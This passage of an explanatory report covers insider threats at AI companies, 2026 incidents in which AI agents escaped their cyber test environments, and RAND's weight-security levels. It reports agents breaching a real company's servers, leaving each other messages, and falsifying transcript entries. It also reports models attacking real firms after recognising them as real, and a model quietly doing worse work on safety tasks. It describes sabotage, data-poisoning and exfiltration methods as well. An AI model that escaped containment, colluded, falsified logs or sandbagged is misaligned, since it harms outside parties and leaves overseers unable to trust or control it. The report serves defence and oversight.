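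In November, ByteDance sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance said in a notice that in June and July 2024 he had written and altered code to attack his team's training runs because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources. According to ByteDance, he denied this and blamed other interns. It is unclear whether the court has ruled, so the sabotage remains the company's allegation.

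On an anonymous web page, people who said they were his victims described a more elaborate attack. They claimed that he altered the team's shared copy of PyTorch, a widely used program for training models, and stopped colleagues' runs at random. They also claimed that he hid commands in saved models, which is technically plausible because some common file formats for saved models can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. They said he attended the meetings where colleagues were looking for the fault and adjusted his attack to what he heard. These details are unverified. If they are true, his colleagues spent weeks treating sabotage as an ordinary bug, as Banerjee and Aarne would expect.

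### Unauthorised changes to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes a chatbot called Grok that answers users on the social network X. Like most chatbots, Grok has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with each conversation. Changing the prompt can alter the model's behaviour at once, without any training. An insider who wants to change what millions of people read may therefore need to edit only a sentence.

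In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found one to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI reversed it after users complained.

The second change to Grok's prompt came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI said that someone had bypassed the company's review process and changed the prompt to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic.

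xAI promised three changes:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts, so that anyone could see and comment on them.
- It would add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review.
- It would have staff on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI has admitted that both changes happened. Who made the second one, and why, is much less clear, because the company didn't name the person. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa himself, so some outsiders doubted that a lone employee was responsible, but xAI published no evidence that would settle the matter.

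Review also can't stop every bad change. A second person can stop a colleague from acting alone, but may still approve a harmful change if nobody has tested its effects. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic replies. xAI blamed an update to the software that feeds instructions to the model. The update had been active for about 16 hours, and xAI didn't describe it as unauthorised.

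### Theft at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Hals reports in *La condamnation d'un ancien ingénieur de Google pour vol de secrets* that prosecutors said Ding began stealing files three years later, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models.

According to the March 2024 indictment, he avoided detection by copying text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account over about a year. A limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him, because a few thousand pages take up very little space.

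Google first detected Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of his own company at an investor event in Beijing. It then searched its records and found the earlier uploads. The indictment also alleges that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if Ding was at work. A badge system that doesn't verify who is holding the badge gives little protection if another employee agrees to scan it, even if that employee doesn't know the reason.

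In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (Hals, 2026). He found that the evidence did support the theft counts. *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which suggests that the controls that missed it for so long were weak.

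Companies also accuse each other of theft when staff change jobs, and these claims can be weak. xAI sued OpenAI after eight of its employees moved there. A judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again that June, the second time without letting xAI amend it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that the judge saw much of the alleged misconduct as routine hiring, such as asking a candidate about past projects.

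### The recorder at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. A grand jury indicted him on 27 October on one count of unlawfully intercepting spoken conversations, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent.

According to the complaint, on 30 September OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) dates the installation to about 28 September. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several days, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

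On 5 October, cameras allegedly showed the engineer entering the room and checking behind the television. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that security staff later that day found a second, similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. OpenAI says it identified him through its own investigation and then went to the FBI. Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'* reports that the company found no sign that anyone had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

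CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes an October filing in which prosecutors allege that the engineer used his wife's chatbot account to research a recorder that starts when people speak. They also say his phone held photographs of at least one other hidden recorder, and that his notes suggested he meant to collect the devices before leaving the company.

According to the November filings, the recording went on for longer than the two days between the device's installation and its discovery. Prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September on his computer, sorted by date and renamed by subject. Some had AI-written transcripts, and he appeared to have uploaded at least some to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*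 (2026). Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, puts the total at more than 160 hours, including at least one meeting with a foreign government. If these claims are right, OpenAI missed weeks of recording even though it found one device quickly.

The main dispute is about his purpose. Prosecutors stress that he was often in contact with people linked to the Saudi government, and that a member of the royal family had urged him to join a Saudi AI project. He also had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia dated three days after his arrest. His lawyers deny that he had covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overcurious tinkerer. They say he was about to start parental leave and that his wife had to leave the United States because of immigration rules, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI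 staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

The government's position has been unclear. In mid-November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November, they told the court they had found trade-secret material on his computer. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse released him that day on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

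The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody. A hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. The Ding ruling is a reason to be cautious about calling this a spy case, because evidence that someone took secrets doesn't establish that he took them for a government.

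### How the misuse came to light

The table takes the accusations as true, in order to ask which controls would have mattered.

| Case | Who or what revealed it | How long it lasted | Control most likely to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Apparently colleagues whose training runs kept failing | About two months | Approval for changes to shared training code; file formats that can't run commands |
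| Grok, February 2025 | Users who asked for its instructions | Probably days | Approval by a second person |
| Grok, May 2025 | Users who saw strange replies | Hours | Approval that nobody could bypass |
| Ding | New uploads, then his appearance in Beijing | About a year of uploads, found seven months after they stopped | Blocking uploads to personal accounts; narrower access to files |
| Alfozan | A security check of the room | At least three weeks | A locked room, more frequent searches and disabled USB ports |

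No single control would have dealt with all five cases. The two-person rule fits the Grok cases best, because one edit did the damage and a colleague could have read it in a minute, but it would not have helped with the recorder. Least privilege would have helped in several cases, including the one at OpenAI. According to NDTV, Alfozan allegedly used an AI tool for employees there to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An AI assistant that can search all of a company's documents makes loose permissions more dangerous, because an insider no longer has to know where to look. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers also called for tighter limits on employees' access after the arrest.

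Background checks look less useful. Nothing public suggests that Ding had a record that should have stopped Google from hiring him, and he reportedly worked there for three years before the thefts began. The ByteDance intern's alleged grievance also arose on the job.

These cases show that people inside AI companies have misused their access, but they are far too few to estimate how often it happens. None of them involves a covert, lasting change to a frontier model's behaviour, and no other public case appears to either. The Grok changes came closest, but they altered the model's instructions, not its weights, and users noticed them quickly. ByteDance's intern allegedly did covert, lasting damage, but he did it to a research project, and by disrupting training rather than planting hidden behaviour.

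The lack of such a case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since investigators often missed planted behaviour even in experiments. If insiders had secretly altered three frontier models, and each alteration had an independent one in five chance of becoming public, the chance that none would have become public is 0.8³, or about 51%.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

Controls on insiders can also catch people who say they were trying to make the company safer. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, Hugging Face.

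Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He points out that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In their open letter, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

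OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, which the researchers had feared it might abandon.

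Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't said which information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, and the researchers say nobody has explained the charge to them, so they can't rebut it. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work.

A similar dispute had arisen earlier, after OpenAI reportedly dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for alleged leaking. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said the leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to outside researchers for comment after removing the sensitive parts. OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims.

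A company that has just found a recorder in its executive conference room has good reason to be strict about secrets. It can't let staff excuse any disclosure by calling it safety work, because a thief could say the same. But outside assessors are also a safeguard, and they depend on employees answering their questions frankly. If employees think they could be fired for talking to an assessor, they will say less, and the assessor may miss a fault that the company has also missed.

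Clearer rules would remove some of the conflict. OpenAI and an assessor could agree in writing on which employees may discuss which systems, and a second person could check documents before employees send them outside the company. If a dispute still arose, someone outside the employee's chain of command could compare what he sent with what the agreement allowed.

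## AI tests that failed to contain or measure the model in 2026

The attack that METR investigated began as a safety test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems, and the models broke into real ones at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had also attacked real organisations during tests, and OpenAI disclosed more cases of its own. These tests were supposed to run in a test environment, a computer system sealed off from the outside world.

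### How a test reached Hugging Face

The OpenAI test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an AI agent must exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests before release to learn what a model could do for an attacker and which safeguards it needs. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the models' full ability. The models also ran without the instructions they get in OpenAI's products, and without a second model to review risky actions.

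That left the models' own training, the isolation of the test environment, and security alerts. Each agent worked on its own virtual computer, with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents. But agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a package server that was connected to the internet. The agents found flaws in this server that let them reach the internet, and also used it to leave messages for one another. The barrier around the agents and the barriers between them both failed because they depended on the same server. The duplicate cooling systems at Browns Ferry had a similar weakness because their cables ran close together.

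OpenAI rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had brought it down. It blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but the tests still depended on the same shared server. The next day, agents reached the internet through it again, using a previously unknown flaw.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began,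 over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The test was also a flawed measure of ability. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these probably had no solution. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out the correct flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent that submitted its flag would have passed, and OpenAI would have credited it with an ability it hadn't shown.

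### Warnings that didn't stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of the package server. The leaders of the response still didn't understand why the messages mattered, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

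Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems prompted a second investigation, which found stolen Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, the two companies shared their findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

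OpenAI already used AI monitors to read models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but it hadn't run them on these tests. This gap is harder to excuse than the missing filters, because a monitor that only reads and raises alarms needn't affect the score, while a filter that blocks hacking would have spoiled a test of hacking. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI refined its monitoring during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. OpenAI also might not have acted on the alert, since it had let the same test continue on 27 June.

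Outsiders can't confirm much of this from the METR investigation, because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The two accounts also seem to differ on whether the agents altered the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although all the false entries they saw were small trials. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may be describing different logs, but investigators need a record that the system under test can't edit.

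OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, locked away the weights of the research model that had led the attack, and removed the package server from the test environment. High-risk code must now run behind two separate network barriers, one around each virtual computer and one around the whole cluster. This deals directly with the shared cause, provided the barriers don't rely on the same software or administrator. OpenAI also requires monitoring of models' reasoning during training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model whose test version took part in the attack. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

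The company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good outputs, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its findings on 26 August. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a repeat as agents become more capable.

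### One contractor, four companies

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic began searching its own test records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All six involved a test environment built by Irregular, a contractor that runs cyber tests for several AI developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

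The earliest case dated from April, and neither company noticed until late July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed either. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had only a 12% chance of picking any of the six. A tester could have checked the connection far more easily by trying to open an outside website from the test machine. Anthropic lists checking internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time among the safeguards that could have prevented the incidents.

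With the filters off and the connection open, the outcome depended on each model's judgement. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers. It had considered whether it was on the real internet, but decided it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded the target was real.

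In this case, a model behaved worse because it believed it was in a test, whereas developers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises one. Telling a model that nothing around it is real removes one of its reasons for caution, so testers need to be sure the statement is true.

Other customers of Irregular had the same problem. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI said in early August that a misconfigured environment at Irregular had let its models reach the internet, and that a fictional target's name had matched a real web address. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of its models internet access. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven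 weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then confirmed that the breaches all four companies disclosed were part of the same issue.

This was a common-cause failure across four competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each traced their cases to Irregular's environment, and two of the accounts give the same web address, which makes a shared fault more likely. For Google, the link depends on Irregular's confirmation. The four cases are no more independent than the failures of the three reactors at Fukushima. Constantin similarly concludes that the pattern is better evidence of how developers manage suppliers than of what their models can do.

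Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario". This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents used a different fictional scenario, unless Irregular means something broader by "scenario". Irregular also has a commercial reason to present the breaches as one fault. It declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), and its later findings gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that there was "a lot of marketing spin in there".

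The connection was open because of a shared supplier, but each customer could have checked it. Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, months after some of the breaches, so the developers' own checks had apparently missed it too.

| Barrier | OpenAI's test, July | Anthropic's tests with Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | Off on purpose | Off on purpose |
| The model's training | Many agents joined in, though some refused | One model stopped; two carried on |
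| No internet access | Failed through flaws in the package server | Never in place |
| Separation between agents | Failed through the same server | Played no reported part |
| Monitoring during the test | Security alerts worked, but staff let testing continue; nothing monitored the models' reasoning | No effective real-time monitoring |

In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models got out by exploiting unknown flaws, whereas in the breaches at Irregular, Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. In a third kind of case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Better checks on contractors would not have prevented that incident or the Hugging Face attack.

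### When the tested object is dangerous

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the Hugging Face incident was like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers (*Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*). Unlike most product tests, a test flight can kill people who aren't taking part.

Aviation deals with this partly by keeping test flights away from people. American rules confine them to open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. Crews begin with taxiing and gentle manoeuvres, and fly faster only after engineers have studied the earlier results. During a flight, engineers can watch the readings live and tell the pilot to stop. Before a deliberately dangerous manoeuvre, such as a spin, the team may fit a temporary parachute to the tail to help the aircraft recover.

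AI developers could copy some of the precautions used in flight tests. OpenAI gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow, and found that agents with more reasoning were more likely to use the message board. It could have started with a few agents and short runs, read the logs, and then lengthened the runs. Switching off a filter, like spinning an aircraft on purpose, calls for temporary protection, such as a network with no route to the internet and someone watching who has the authority to stop the test.

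The comparison with aircraft testing has limits because distance offers little protection on the internet, where an escaped model can reach a company on another continent in a fraction of a second. Unlike an aircraft, a model can also search for a way out of its test environment. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents achieved things together that they probably couldn't have achieved alone, so starting small might not have revealed the worst behaviour either. Developers therefore have to design the test environment as they would design a defence against an intelligent attacker, even if they expect the model to behave well.

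### A model that does worse work on safety

Companies increasingly use AI models to write the software for safety tests. In autumn 2026, OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was doing this kind of work badly, a problem that better isolation wouldn't solve. The model abandoned solutions that worked, added unnecessary steps, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. One project, a test for sabotage by models, was stuck for days until OpenAI's researchers switched to another model.

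OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. It graded the results against lists, hidden from Astra, of what a good solution should include. According to results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, Astra completed about 10% of the listed items when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

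The most alarming explanation is that Astra was deliberately sabotaging safety research. Nate Soares of MIRI took the result as a sign that developers don't understand what happens inside their models and should back off. But Marcus Williams, who described the results, said there was no evidence of a strategy. He suggested that the model finds such tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. Safety researchers often ask a model to write attacks or train another model to evade monitoring, and these requests resemble ones that developers train models to reject. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, favoured a similar explanation.

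Some evidence supports this milder account. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, and the gap shrank substantially when OpenAI excluded every run in which the model's reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. This doesn't prove that doubt caused the poor work, because excluding those runs may also have removed the most dangerous-sounding tasks. Even if doubt was the cause, it wouldn't excuse concealment. Neel Nanda, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that a well-behaved model would tell the user that it didn't want to help.

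For someone relying on a test, the model's motive matters less than how hard the shortfall is to see. Most of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and runs where the reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. OpenAI's monitors hadn't flagged the behaviour as misalignment in most of the troubled sessions that researchers had noticed. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI thinks the 0.25% figure may understate the problem, since the model can also underperform without stating a decision to do so in its reasoning.

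If a model like this builds a safety test, it may leave out checks it would have included in other work. Another model could then pass because the test was poor, and the result would look the same as a pass on a good test. If a company uses one model to build all its tests, the same checks could be missing from every one. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Astra completed few rubric items under either description, so the tasks must have been hard, and the gap might be different on simpler work.

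A company can check an AI-built test in ways that take fairly little effort. It can plant known faults in a model and see whether the test finds them. It can also have a second model build the same test independently, or describe the task without mentioning safety and compare the results. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a reasonable second model because it didn't share this weakness, though it may share others.

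### The case for testing and publishing

Developers argue that tests exist to find such failures. Anthropic says that it tests models before release because it doesn't yet know what they can do. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. If so, attackers will be able to do what OpenAI's agents did whether or not it runs tests, and defenders benefit from knowing early. OpenAI also reported the flaws in the package server to its maker, which could then protect other users.

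OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its records. Within days it had found breaches going back to April and begun telling the victims. Irregular told the affected developers about the fault later that month. If OpenAI had not published, the open connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

This is a good argument for testing and for publishing the results, but it doesn't justify running a dangerous test on a system the model could escape from. Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. Publication has also been slow. Transformer reports that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose another incident, in which an unreleased model got onto the internet and posted its test results publicly against instructions. The four companies that used Irregular made their announcements over seven weeks, and Irregular says it timed its own account to follow theirs. A contractor's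 other customers don't know to check their own records until they hear about a fault.

A developer that publishes its failures also risks more embarrassment than one that doesn't look for them. Wijk and colleagues write that they had this in mind while drafting their findings, because harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again. They say that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

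## What policies, standards and laws require

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) advises developers to install software that repeatedly tries to reach an outside server from within the system that stores a model's weights. A similar simple check could have exposed the open internet connection in Irregular's test environment two years later. But RAND recommended the check for stored weights, not test environments, and only from the fourth of its five security levels.

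Much of what companies and lawmakers have since written about AI security also concentrates on keeping weights from leaving the building.

### RAND's five levels

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups. They include running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, breaking into a data centre and attacking a supplier. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real organisations. RAND asked experts how likely each of five kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, was to succeed with each method. Eight methods were probably beyond the three weakest kinds but feasible for stronger ones, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

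One group of methods relies on people inside the company. An attacker can bribe or threaten an employee, train an agent to pass the company's interviews, or gain influence by investing. RAND points out that a recruiter doesn't have to reveal whom he works for. He could claim to represent a campaign to slow AI down and approach an engineer who thinks it is advancing too fast. The engineer might then help a foreign government without knowing it, and a check for foreign loyalties would miss him.

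The security levels match the five kinds of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access according to role; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | None designed for insiders, though staff can't edit the logs |
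| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Background checks on all staff; screening every six months for those with sensitive access; two people to approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | A reliability programme like the US military's for people with direct access to weights; a 24-hour wait before changes to the code that controls access |
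| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters the area where weights are stored |

RAND's definition of security level 2 (SL2) excludes insider threats, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. A company's claim to meet SL2 therefore doesn't cover threats from its own staff.

At SL3, RAND suggests letting no more than 100 people run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits output. No more than 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to make copies. Its experts disagreed strongly about such numbers. Some thought weights couldn't be secure if more than a few dozen people had access, while others thought a limit that low would be unnecessary or unworkable.

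RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if the security team believes it would hold after all the others failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, RAND considers the whole system to have failed. This is better than just counting safeguards, but the team could be wrong about which layers are independent, especially if one administrator maintains all eight.

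In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states.

The SL5 Task Force has since worked on how to build systems that meet that level. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders a plan that should include high-security computing centres for the government's own AI. It also allows agencies to do joint security research that companies "cannot undertake alone".

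### Theft and tampering

RAND's security levels are meant to protect model weights from theft and copying, and its list of attacks omits poisoned training data. A company could therefore meet Security Level 4 (SL4) without checking its training data for sabotage.

Some of RAND's measures would still make sabotage harder:

- If two people have to approve a change to sensitive code, one person can't quietly plant a fault in it.
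- If staff can't edit the logs, a saboteur can't erase the record of what he did.
- If changes wait for 24 hours, colleagues have time to notice one that an attacker pushed through overnight.
- If the company keeps a "gold image", a read-only copy of approved software, it can compare the software in use against it and investigate any difference.

RAND notes that developers could extend gold images to protect a whole system from tampering. The method suits a finished model, whose weights shouldn't change, but it can't do much during training, when the weights are supposed to change at every step.

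Other measures stop only theft. For example, RAND suggests that researchers could train a model through an interface that accepts inputs and corrections but never lets them read the weights. A researcher using it couldn't copy the model but could still train a backdoor into it, because the interface lets researchers change the model's behaviour. To guard against sabotage, the company would also have to control what researchers send through it.

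### What each control stops, and what it costs researchers

Vetting can reveal a false employment history or undisclosed ties to a foreign state, but not a grievance that starts later, so RAND recommends repeated screening. Every extra check delays hiring, and researchers may prefer a rival that asks fewer questions about their private lives. At SL4, RAND adds occasional integrity tests. RAND acknowledges that nobody knows how well these tests predict misconduct, but says some kinds have deterred misconduct.

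Least privilege limits the damage that one person, or someone with a stolen password, can do. At SL3, permissions also expire unless staff renew them. The drawback is that a researcher who notices something odd in another team's results may have to wait a day to see the data behind them. RAND warns that many current tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings wouldn't meet its rules, because they give the user full access to the weights. Safety researchers rely on some of these tools to look for hidden behaviour.

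Two-party approval stops a lone insider who can't deceive or recruit a colleague. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. Such copies are rare, so this takes little staff time. Approving changes to training code takes more. If a team makes 500 changes a week and each takes 20 minutes to review, the reviews take about 167 hours, the weekly work of about four full-time engineers. Many software teams already review changes to catch ordinary bugs, so the added work may be smaller.

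RAND says nobody should be able to bypass the approval for changes to sensitive code, as someone did at xAI in May 2025. It defines sensitive code to include any code that can access the model weights, which should cover most training code. The definition doesn't cover training data, so an engineer could still add 250 poisoned documents without approval.

Signed records would fill part of that gap. Like the signed checksums that Banerjee and Aarne propose, a signed record of the data and code in each training run would reveal whether someone had swapped them later. At SL4, RAND recommends a similar standard for ordinary software, called SLSA, but warns that it mainly shows how a program was built and doesn't rule out malicious code in the source. A signature also wouldn't reveal data that someone had poisoned before it was signed. Researchers would lose some freedom to experiment, because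 every run would have to start from registered files. Exempting small experiments would help, provided their data couldn't get into a large run later.

**Limits on outgoing data** protect against theft because frontier models are large. RAND suggests letting an approved researcher take 1 GB of results a month out of a protected system. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to copy a model of 1 TB (1,000 GB).

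A thief could do much better than that. If the company stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief can keep only four of them and still have a model that works fairly well. RAND adds that a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous in some designs. The thief would then need

1,000 GB × 4/16 × 1/4 = 62.5 GB

which would take one person about five years, or 50 people working together about five weeks. RAND recommends a large safety margin for this reason, but its own example doesn't leave one. It suggests capping total output at about 1% of the weights' size per year, while 50 researchers with 1 GB a month could take out 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model. The model would have to be 60 times larger to stay within the 1% limit.

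RAND's experts also disagreed about these limits. Some thought they were very useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

Reporting channels take up little research time. RAND wants staff to be able to report any security risk to the leadership easily. At SL4, staff should also know whom to contact outside the organisation, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior executive. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. In the other cases, staff might have had nothing to report. Channels also fail if employees fear dismissal for using them, as some at OpenAI might after the dispute over its dismissals.

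### The companies' own policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies as of December 2025. Eleven promised to protect model weights, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Several companies have rewritten their policies since then.

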